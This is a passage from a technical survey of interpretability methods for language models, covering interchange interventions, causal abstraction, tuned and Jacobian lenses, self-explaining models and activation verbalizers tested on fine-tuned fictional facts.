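An interchange intervention can also have exactly the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first stores the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it were not always zero.

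Suppose the input is 2, and a researcher patches in the value from a run with input 6 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units. The hidden units change from (2, 0, 2) to (4, 2, 2), so the output is $2 \times 2 + 2 = 6$. Patching the third unit would have given the same output. The patch works because it uses the difference between the two runs in the first unit to activate the second, which the network never does by itself. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores its input in the first two units.

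Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Each sentence in their task names two people, repeats one of the names as the giver of something, and stops just before the recipient's name. If the two people are Mary and John and the giver is John, the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model tracks the position of the repeated name, and had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. The team nevertheless trained a direction in that MLP so that patching it would push the model towards the wrong name. They trained another in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100 means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

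| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The entire activation | −8 | 123.6 |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. If the direction carries the signal, removing this part should make no difference, but removing it eliminated most of the effect. Patching the whole MLP even made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. For the residual-stream direction, the disconnected part is the part that the relevant attention heads ignore, and this direction passed both checks.

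The MLP result wasn't due to overfitting, since the team tested the direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP may really contain the signal, in two places whose effects normally cancel. But they find this implausible, because their argument predicts such a direction in nearly every MLP that lies between two components exchanging information. They also concede that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in the three-unit network, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix the MLP with other components.

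### Causal abstraction and learned alignment maps

Sometimes the hypothesis is a whole algorithm rather than a single direction. Researchers can use the causal abstraction framework to test whether a network implements the algorithm, by checking whether interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

In a standard example, the task is to answer "yes" if two pairs of objects both match or both differ, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm computes $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $B_2$, whether the second pair matches, then answers "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. Given two circles followed by a square and a star, $B_1$ is true and $B_2$ is false, so the answer is "no". If a researcher replaces $B_1$ with its value from an input whose first pair differs, both are false and the answer becomes "yes". A network that implements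 this algorithm should change its answer in the same way when the researcher makes the same swap in the part of the network that holds $B_1$. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

To find the part that holds $B_1$, researchers usually train an alignment map, a reversible function $\phi$ that converts an activation into new coordinates. They reserve some coordinates for $B_1$, copy those from the source input, keep the rest from the base input, and convert back:

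$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_{B_1},\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

The most common method, distributed alignment search, keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and trains only the map. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log p(y_A \mid h')$$

where $y_A$ is the algorithm's answer after the swap and $p$ is the probability that the network gives it.

An alignment map, like a probe, is trained on labels that come from the researcher's hypothesis. The probe learns to match those labels, while the map learns to make the network behave like the researcher's algorithm. High accuracy is evidence that the network uses that algorithm only if the map would have done worse on a network that worked differently. Makelov and colleagues used this training method to find a misleading direction in GPT-2.

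### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a map with no limit on its flexibility can fit any algorithm for a task to any network, provided that:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
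4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption also underlies Pimentel and colleagues' proof that activations contain as much information about a label as the sentence does. This assumption allows a flexible map to work like a lookup table. The map can identify the input from the activation, compute what $B_1$ should be, and write it into the reserved coordinates. After the swap, the conversion back can produce an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The match is then a tool-supplied answer, because the map itself computes the algorithm's steps.

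Because of the fifth assumption, the proof doesn't cover networks that cannot do the task, so Sutter and colleagues rely on experiments for those. They compared linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activation, with non-linear ones built from small reversible networks. On the two-pairs task, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seems to show where the network computes $B_1$ and $B_2$. Non-linear maps had nearly perfect accuracy at every layer, and still had over 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights.

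They then used Pythia language models and the task with the two names. The algorithm's intermediate variable is whether the names appear in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. The two smallest models never learned the task, but non-linear maps could still align them with the algorithm. Alignment reached 100 per cent for randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map aligned it nearly perfectly with the algorithm at every stage of training.

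The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training can still fail to find it. This happened with one algorithm, which copies the first object and then compares everything in a single step. Its accuracy on the two-pairs task stayed at about 50 per cent even with non-linear maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for it on only 1,000 examples, accuracy on those examples exceeded 99 per cent, so the maps probably lacked the capacity to fit this algorithm on the full dataset.

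### Linear maps, new inputs and random networks

One reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues have good evidence for this from networks they trained to compute a logical formula with one of two known algorithms. In a network trained on the first algorithm, a linear map gave perfect accuracy for that algorithm and about 75 per cent for the other. In a network trained on the second, a linear map gave 100 per cent for the second and about 65 per cent for the first. Non-linear maps gave almost perfect accuracy for both algorithms in both networks.

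Restricting the map to a linear one assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. If it doesn't, the map can miss an algorithm that the network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model (*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, 2025), but small recurrent networks can have them. In one such network, the direction of a vector represents a symbol and its length represents the symbol's position in a sequence.

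Linearity isn't sufficient either, since the misleading direction in GPT-2 was linear. Wu and colleagues replied that the illusion may come from how Makelov and colleagues evaluated the patches, and that it depends on the definition of causality used. Even so, the difference between the effects of patching one direction and patching the whole MLP would be a reason not to conclude from the patch alone that the variable is there.

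Geiger and colleagues prefer to ask whether the algorithm predicts what the network does on new inputs. They accept the theorem and compare it to Putnam's and Searle's arguments that a loose enough definition of computation lets almost any physical system count as running any program. They grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that every such implementation explains anything. A child who solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing two relations should also be able to solve it with arrows. An algorithm that only fits the original examples gives no reason to expect this.

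The experiment with names supports this reply. Sutter and colleagues first tested their maps on new sentences that reused the names from the training sentences. When they changed the names too, even the non-linear maps failed on the random network but remained perfect on the trained one. The test assumes that the model stores the variable the same way for new inputs. If it used a different code for arrows than for faces, a correct map for faces would fail on arrows. Success on new inputs also doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, because the misleading direction in GPT-2 worked with new names too.

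A third option is to compare the trained network with random ones, which would have exposed the perfect scores on the names task at once. This works best if the map can exploit both kinds of network equally well, which isn't always true. The two smallest Pythia models were harder to align after training than before, possibly because training had made their activations more alike. The comparison is also too weak to choose between algorithms, and relying on it alone can lead researchers to accept the wrong one. On the logical formula, non-linear maps often scored just over 80 per cent on random networks but almost 100 on a trained network, even for the algorithm that network wasn't trained to use.

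### Whether the direction has the right name

Suppose a direction passes all of these checks. The model uses it, and the researcher may still be wrong about what it stands for. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 Small to compute

$$y = (a \text{ and } b) \text{ or } c$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each true half the time. They searched for a part of the network that held the final answer $y$, and at one early position found a direction with an interchange accuracy of about 78 per cent. That looks like an imperfect copy of the answer. When they sorted the inputs by whether the swaps worked, they found that the direction did well among inputs where "$a$ and $b$" was false. On those inputs $y$ equals $c$, so a direction that carried only $c$ would look like the answer.

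A direction for $c$ alone would do about this well by accident. Swapping in $c$ gives a different result from swapping in $y$ only if $c$ is false in the source and "$a$ and $b$" is true in exactly one of the two inputs. For random pairs of inputs the probability of this is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \left(2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4}\right) = \tfrac{3}{16}$$

so the wrong name would score about 81 per cent. If the researchers had tested only inputs where "$a$ and $b$" was false, it would have scored 100.

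Interventions can therefore be aliased in the same way as labels. In Jayabahu's game, a model tells an ally the secret bit and tells a rival the opposite. Suppose a researcher finds a direction on ally trials and calls it "truth". On an ally trial where the bit is 1, patching in the value for 0 should make the model answer 0, whether the direction represents the truth or the answer the rules prescribe. On a rival trial where the bit is 1, the model normally answers 0. The same patch should change its answer to 1 if the direction represents the truth, but leave it at 0 if it represents the prescribed answer.

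## Tuned lenses and explainers trained on measured outputs

Researchers can keep their own theories out of the training labels by using the target model's measured behavior as the labels. The tuned lens learns from the model's final predictions, and some explainer models learn from the results of interventions. These labels can't contain a mistaken idea about what an activation represents, but researchers can still introduce one when they interpret the tool's outputs.

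### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

A language model normally uses its output matrix $W_U$ only once, after the last layer. In 2020 a blogger called nostalgebraist applied it to GPT-2's earlier layers as well, and found that many of them already gave sensible predictions. This method is the logit lens:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that every layer stores a word in the same format as the final layer. This assumption fails badly in some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the word the model had read last.

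The tuned lens first corrects the format with the layer's translator, the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the divergence between the model's final prediction $p$ and the lens's prediction, averaged over a large amount of text:

$$D(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

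The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical. If the model completes "Penguins can" with "fly", training pushes the translator towards "fly".

### How a translator can run ahead of the model

Given the prompt "The colour of the fourth planet from the sun is", the model might first identify the planet as Mars and then retrieve its colour, red. In a simplified example that ignores the rescaling, an activation has only two numbers, which the output matrix uses as the scores for "Mars" and "red". The activation is (2, 0) in a middle layer and (0, 2) by the last layer.

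The logit lens gives "Mars" a probability of $e^2/(e^2 + 1)$, or 0.88, in the middle layer. The model's final prediction gives "red" 0.88, so the divergence is about 1.5. Now suppose the translator is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The translator turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), so the lens gives "red" a probability of 0.88 and the divergence falls to zero, the best possible result in training. But the middle layer contained only "Mars". The translator itself did the last step, from "Mars" to "red", so the tool supplied the answer.

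A real translator has to work on all kinds of text, so it can't simply replace "Mars" with "red". But it can still produce "red" by adding scores. If one part of the activation indicates that the answer will be a colour, the translator can raise the scores of all colours. If another part indicates Mars, it can raise the scores of everything associated with Mars. "Red" gets both increases, so it ends up with the highest score.

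### What the original causal checks rule out

Belrose and colleagues checked whether the same directions affect both the lens's output and the model's. They searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed those directions from the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

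They also checked whether the directions affect the lens and the model in the same way. They replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from another text, and compared how the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction changed. In Pythia 160M, the two changes were more alike in later layers, and somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

This is good evidence that the tuned lens doesn't depend on features the model ignores, but it isn't evidence of whether the lens runs ahead, because a lens that runs ahead would also pass. In the Mars example, removing "Mars" from the middle layer stops both the lens and the model from predicting "red".

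### Evidence that the tuned lens skips steps

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The third was their own Jacobian lens, which replaces the trained translator with a measured average effect:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

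This matrix, averaged over a thousand prompts, describes how a tiny change to the activation at token $t$ would change the final-layer activation at the same token or a later one, $t'$. Because the change is tiny, it doesn't set off the processing that normally follows from thinking about Mars. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains that fitting a translator to the final layer also captures whatever the later layers usually compute.

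On a prompt that leads from Mars to red, the Jacobian lens's top word was first "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also had "Mars" before "red", although its earlier readings were gibberish. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the way through the network and never ranked "Mars" first.

Gurnee and colleagues then assembled six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The tuned lens ranked these concepts lower than the other two lenses did. It found almost none on two of the sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the next token had little chance of finding the concept. When the team measured how well each lens predicted the model's output, the tuned lens was the best at every layer and the Jacobian lens the worst.

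This benchmark could be circular, because it gives the highest score to the lens that finds the concepts researchers expect. The model might get from "the country that makes champagne" to "Paris" through a general association with France, without treating "France" as a step. The team therefore swapped the intermediate concept for another inside the running model, and the answer often changed to match. The reviewer found it especially convincing that, in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked better than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model hadn't reached the answer yet. But in the reviewer's own reproduction with a Qwen model, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

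The Jacobian lens isn't an established replacement. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues, who also found it poor at predicting outputs, but researchers have to decide what a lens is for before calling it better.

Belrose and colleagues call a lens unbiased if it gives each word the same average probability as the final layer does. By that measure, the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and the tuned lens by much less. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes the tuned lens as giving a "substantially less biased view of intermediate-layer content" and uses it to look for intermediate steps like "Mars". Less bias in this sense means closer agreement with the final layer, which isn't evidence of accuracy about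 the middle layers, so the model may have computed "Mars" even if the lens fails to find it.

Other work from 2026 suggests that the effect varies. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used lenses to choose the layer of Gemma-2-2B at which steering would work best. The logit lens identified the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five types of task, while the tuned lens did so for only one. On analogies, the tuned lens was three layers too early, where steering had 8 per cent of its best effect. On arithmetic it was two layers too late, which running ahead can't explain. In a Qwen model, however, the tuned lens recovered geography answers near the last layer, where the logit lens recovered almost none.

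A trained lens also doesn't recover an answer from every vector. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) applied one to vectors that make a model perform a task, and at best the share of the lens's top words related to the correct answer rose from 3.4 to 5.3 per cent. That lens could only rescale each number in the activation separately, so a full translator might have recovered more.

### Whose guess is "the"?

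Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used tuned lenses to argue in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that models start with a crude guess and then refine it. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the lens's top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the", compared with 33 per cent of the model's final predictions.

The guess might come from the lens rather than the model, though. If a translator can't extract anything useful from an early activation, it minimizes divergence by always outputting the average final prediction, which ranks common words highest. Gurnee and colleagues found something close to this in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, where the tuned lens's entire advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

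Gupta and colleagues tested a related explanation, that common words dominate the training. They retrained a lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the divergence by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still its second most frequent top prediction in early layers. They conclude that the early activations do favour common words. The result is hard to interpret, because a fully trained translator should almost stop predicting a word that contributes so little to the divergence, whatever the activation contains. Removing $b_\ell$ and checking whether "the" still comes first would be a more direct test.

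### Controls for the tuned lens

The best available check on the tuned lens's timing is an intervention that doesn't use the lens. Gupta and colleagues took activations from a model classifying the sentiment of a sentence and pasted them into the same layer while it answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this in early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later ones. In three of four models, the switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked the valid options on top. In the fourth, Llama3-8B, the lens was late because it kept ranking "neutral" among the top words, even though that wasn't an option. So the lens doesn't seem to predict the kind of answer long before the model has computed it. The test can't show whether the lens predicts the specific answer too early.

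Prompts whose answer changes late are a stricter test. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2 to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. With the logit lens, the English "flower" ranked first in the middle layers, and the Chinese word took over only near the end. The researchers had avoided the tuned lens because its training would "optimize away" the English stage. Gurnee and colleagues later saw the tuned lens skip that stage on a similar prompt in Claude. In a 12-layer model studied in *Darkness Visible* (2026), "moon" overtook "planet" only in the second-to-last layer. Of the tokens that the tuned lens got right at any layer of that model, about one in seven first came out right in the last two layers, so even a full translator can't always recover the final answer from earlier layers.

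Two further controls appear to be only proposals so far. One is to shuffle the targets, so that the translator is trained to match each activation to the final prediction for some other text. It could then learn only the average prediction, and anything it still displayed would come from the constant. This would settle whether "the" comes from the model or the translator. It couldn't detect a lens that predicts the final output before the model has computed it, because shuffling removes the link between the activation and its own final prediction, which such a lens relies on.

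The other option is to use another model's outputs as targets. Ideally, the second model would be a copy of the first with only its last few layers retrained, so that it gives different answers. The two models would have identical activations in the early layers, so any difference between their lenses' readings there could only come from the training targets.

Belrose and colleagues trained translators on LLaMA and used them on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it. They worked almost as well as translators trained on Vicuna itself. Reusing translators saves effort, but it can mislead researchers who are trying to detect lies. A researcher might train a lens on an honest model and apply it to a copy that has learned to answer "yes" when asked whether penguins can fly. If the lens ranks "no" first in the middle layers, the copy may represent the correct answer and suppress it, or the lens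 may have learned that such activations lead to "no" in the honest model. A lens trained on the lying copy could make the opposite error and rank "yes" first in layers where the copy has not yet computed that answer.

### Three kinds of explanation

The tuned lens can output only a list of words. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainer models to answer questions about a target model in sentences. When a question concerns a vector, they insert it into the explainer's input as if it were a word. They trained three kinds of explanation:

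- The effect of a patch. The target reads "Paris is the capital of" and a list of possible answers. The team replaces its activation at one token, across a block of layers, with the activation from "Rome is the capital of", and records the new answer. The explainer has to state whether the answer changes, and to what.
- The effect of removing a hint. The target answers a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B", and then without it. The explainer again has to state whether the answer changes, and to what.
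- The description of a feature. The explainer gets the direction of a sparse autoencoder's feature and has to describe the text that activates it. The label is a description from Neuronpedia, a public database, which a language model wrote after seeing examples of such text.

Before training, Qwen3-8B gave a completely correct account of how a patch affected it 5 per cent of the time. After training, it did so 64 per cent of the time. For the effect of removing a hint, the rate rose from 9 to 83 per cent.

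### Measured labels and written labels

Only the target model's behaviour determines the labels for patches and hints. The team chose which activations to swap and balanced the examples so that about half changed the answer, but it could not choose which swaps did so. If a researcher believes that a hint influenced an answer, but the answer stays the same without it, the example is still labelled as showing no influence. Anyone who doubts an explanation can also repeat the intervention.

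The meaning of a measured label still depends on how it was measured. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can change a model's output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. An explainer trained on such patches would learn to predict the change correctly, but a reader could still draw the wrong conclusion about how the model works.

The feature descriptions involve more assumptions because they depend on how the autoencoder splits up activations and on the guesses of the language model that wrote them. The explainer learns to reproduce those guesses. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare the explainer's descriptions with the labels on held-out features, and the explainer scored 76 out of 100. This score measures agreement with another model's guesses.

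The team also examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero. It attributed 43.5 per cent of the zero scores to poor labels, 11 per cent to the judge, 18 per cent to features too rare to describe well, and the remaining 28 per cent or so to errors by the explainer. One feature was active on phrases like "rather than". Its label mentioned technical terms for computational processes, but the explainer described it as marking comparisons or contrasts. The judge marked this description wrong, although the explainer had evidently learned to do more than copy its labels.

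A second score is better grounded because it depends on measured activations, which limits how high a wrong description can score. In this standard test, a language model called the simulator predicts from a description where the feature is active, and the score is how well its predictions correlate with the real activations. The explainer's descriptions scored 45.1, slightly higher than the 43.3 for the Neuronpedia labels it was trained on. But the team had trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels too, so it may favour descriptions in their style. Heap and colleagues' results with random networks also show that even an accurate description of a feature isn't evidence that the network learned it.

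### Self-knowledge or similarity

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a model explains itself better than another model can, which they call privileged access. On the measured labels it did in every comparison. The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers:

| What the explainer predicts | Target | Explained by itself | By itself, without the activation | Explained by the other model |
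|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a patch | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 54.1 |
| Effect of a patch | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 |
| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | none given | 58.1 |
| Effect of removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | none given | 56.7 |

The fourth column casts doubt on the idea that the explainer examines its own internal state. Even without the patched activation, each model explained itself better than the other model could explain it with the activation. Adding the activation improved scores by only about 4 points for Qwen and 3 for Llama.

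A simpler explanation is that the explainer starts as a copy of the target. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen will answer without the hint by answering the question itself. Llama has learned different facts and will often answer differently. In the patching task, half of the correct explanations give the target's original answer, which a copy can also produce. This counts as privileged access under Li and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a model explain itself more accurately than other models do. But the explainer would be repeating the target's task, which it can do without any information about the target's internal steps.

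The explainer does need to read the vector for feature descriptions, and its score tracks how similar it is to the target model. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 with the judge and the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, a difference within the margin of error. The two models' activations are 97 per cent similar by one of the team's measures. Qwen, whose activations are almost completely dissimilar, scored 70.3. Qwen fell much further behind on whole activations, which none of the explainers had seen in training. The simulator scores were 49.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 49.3 for Llama-3-8B and 21.1 for Qwen. Even an untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.3, using the best of five attempts.

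Format seems to explain much of this. Llama-3.1-70B is far more capable, but its activations are longer, so it needs a learned conversion to read the smaller model's vectors. The score on whole activations was 12.6 when the conversion started from random numbers, and rose to 33.8 when the team first trained the conversion to match the two models' activations. Li and colleagues agree that similarity predicts how well an explainer does.

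When they repeated the feature descriptions with Gemma-2-9B as the target, its instruction-tuned version was the best explainer, with a score of 57. Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43, and Llama scored 34. Being closely related to the target helped, but being identical to it mattered less than following instructions well.

Researchers could separate self-knowledge from similarity by patching two near-identical models, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in the same way and keeping only the cases where the effects differ. They would then train a copy of each model to explain Llama-3.1-8B. If the Llama-3.1-8B explainer still did better on those cases, shared knowledge and a shared format would be much weaker explanations for its advantage, although it could still be repeating the target's task.

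## Verbalizers tested on models with planted facts

Like an explainer model, a verbalizer that starts as a copy of its target may be answering from its own knowledge. Researchers can test for this by training the target on a planted fact that no other model could know, such as the favourite food of a person who doesn't exist, and checking whether a verbalizer without this training can report it.

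### Putting one model's activations into another

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use a language model as a verbalizer without training it for the job. To see whether an activation contains the largest city in the United States, they run the model on a sentence that mentions the country and store the activation at "States". They then run the model on "The largest city in x", replace the activation at "x" with the stored one, and let the model continue the text. In symbols,

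$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell)$$

where $h_i^\ell$ is the stored activation from layer $\ell$ and token $i$, and $\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*}$ is the one it replaces in the second run. If both runs use the same model, $f$ can leave the activation unchanged. For two different models, $f$ is a learned conversion.

The layers after the replacement still process the activation as usual. If the stored activation identifies only the country, these layers can retrieve "New York", in which case the answer comes from the tool. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that these layers can add information. In one example, they took activations from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in the language model Vicuna. The activation from the first layer or two produced "Country in the United Kingdom", and the one from layer 6 produced a description of Diana that included the years 1961–1997.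 The layer 6 activation evidently identified Diana, but the dates could have come from the layers that generated the description.

They also compared Patchscopes with linear probes on 12 tasks, using the model GPT-J. Patchscopes did significantly better on six. For example, it named a country's currency correctly 51.0 per cent of the time, compared with 17.7 per cent for the probe. But they used only examples that GPT-J could already complete correctly, and they counted Patchscopes as right if inserting the activation at any layer produced the answer. The probe made one prediction per example, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing it.

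*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains the verbalizer instead. OpenAI's o1-preview writes the training answers, which are about the target's instructions, such as to act like a pirate. Pan and colleagues take the target's activations from a middle layer and insert them at the start of the verbalizer's network. They sometimes leave out the activations at the instruction's tokens to stop the verbalizer from reading the instruction directly. The verbalizer then has to rely on traces of the instruction in later tokens, which may still include some of the instruction's wording.

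Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extend this training to about a million examples. An oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question. At each placeholder, Karvonen and colleagues add a vector $v_i$ from the target to the oracle's own activation $h_i$, after rescaling it to the same length:

$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

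If $h_i$ has length 10 and $v_i$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, the oracle's activation changes by (6, 8). The training examples are of three kinds:

- 64,000 questions about instructions, from Pan and colleagues' dataset.
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions about a piece of text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- 600,000 exercises in which the oracle gets activations from a stretch of text and has to predict the words just before or after it.

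Some of the true and false statements come from the same collection that Marks and Tegmark used for their truth probes. An oracle that answers "Is this statement true?" may therefore be judging how likely the statement is, just as a probe might. The word-prediction exercises avoid this problem because the text provides the right answers. But they reward the oracle for recovering nearby text, the same shortcut that makes its other answers hard to interpret.

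### What a model can answer from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, retested Patchscopes and the LatentQA verbalizer on six tasks from the earlier papers. In one, the target reads text that mentions the United States and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. They added a baseline that gets no activations. It is the same language model, and it sees only the input text and the question. These are the average accuracies over the six tasks:

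| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes came last even though Li and colleagues again counted it as right if any layer produced the answer.

The tie on Llama 3 doesn't prove that the LatentQA verbalizer ignores what the target knows. The verbalizer and the target started as the same model, so a verbalizer that read the target's knowledge would give much the same answers as one that relied on its own. Scores on these tasks therefore don't show which of the two a verbalizer is doing, although good scores had been part of the evidence for both methods.

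A verbalizer built from a different model would have different knowledge, but the one Li and colleagues tested was too inaccurate to serve as a control. They trained Ministral to read Llama 3's activations, and it scored 0.00 on currencies and no more than 0.20 on any task.

They then tested whether the activations contain enough of the input text for a verbalizer to answer from that text. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3 on 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset to reconstruct each passage from its layer-15 activations. For the six tasks, they used this copy to reconstruct the input text, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama 3 that never saw the activations. Its average accuracy was 0.64. The LatentQA verbalizer averaged 0.61 on activations from the same layer, although it was still more accurate on the two tasks about athletes.

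Text inversion is therefore a workable strategy when the verbalizer gets activations for every token. Reconstructions were poorer with a single activation, and the best version of the two-stage method averaged about 0.31. The experiment shows that verbalizers could get their scores through text inversion, but not that they do.

### PersonaQA, step by step

Li and colleagues' main experiment uses a dataset called PersonaQA:

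1. Invent a set of people and give each one a country, a favourite food, drink, sport and board game, and a favourite kind of music.
2. Write biographies of them and interviews with them, and train the target model on these texts.
3. Give the target a prompt that names one of the people but doesn't mention these facts, and store its activations.
4. Ask a verbalizer that never saw the biographies about the person.

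They made three versions of the facts. The first follows stereotypes. In Karvonen and colleagues' later reconstruction of the dataset, for example, Ahmed Hassan comes from Egypt and likes koshari, an Egyptian dish. The second version shuffles the facts among the people, so that Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy and like jollof rice. In the third, even the names, countries and foods are made up.

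A target trained on the shuffled facts is a counterfactual model. It sees the same name as a target trained on the stereotyped facts, but it has learned a different country to go with it. If the verbalizer reads what the target has learned, its answer should change. If it guesses from the name, its answer should stay the same. The table gives accuracies for two of the six attributes, measured against what each target had learned:

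| Attribute | Facts | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Stereotyped | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Country | Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Country | Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Board game | Stereotyped | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Board game | Shuffled | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Board game | Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first row alone does not show that the LatentQA verbalizer reads the target's knowledge, even though it was right twice as often as the text-only model. Li and colleagues attribute much of its lead to its training in giving short answers. They accept an answer only if it appears within 20 tokens, and the untrained model tends to ramble.

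On the shuffled facts, the LatentQA verbalizer's accuracy on country fell to 0.03. Li and colleagues also compared its answers with the stereotyped facts, which this target had never learned, and found that they matched those better than they matched the shuffled facts. The verbalizer seems to have recovered the name from the activations and then guessed what a person with that name would be like. The low accuracy alone could also be explained by a failure to read the activations.

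Li and colleagues think Patchscopes guessed the right game by chance in the apparent exception, its score of 0.27 on shuffled board games. It gets one attempt for every layer, and there aren't many well-known board games.

### Whether poor generalisation explains the failures

The zero scores on the invented facts are weaker evidence than they look, because a verbalizer would score zero whether it failed to read the fact or read it but couldn't express it. It might detect that the target associates a person with a certain country and still be unable to produce a made-up name it has never seen. The shuffled facts don't have this problem, because Italy and jollof rice are ordinary words to any language model.

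The facts may also be hard to find in the activations. A model given only a name need not retrieve the person's favourite food. Li and colleagues made a larger set of 200 invented people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute, and trained a linear probe on the target's activations. Its accuracy on people left out of its training was between 0.18 and 0.38. The target may be able to answer a question about a fact even if its activation for the name doesn't contain that fact. If so, even a perfect verbalizer would do badly, and part of the verbalizers' failure would come from the test.

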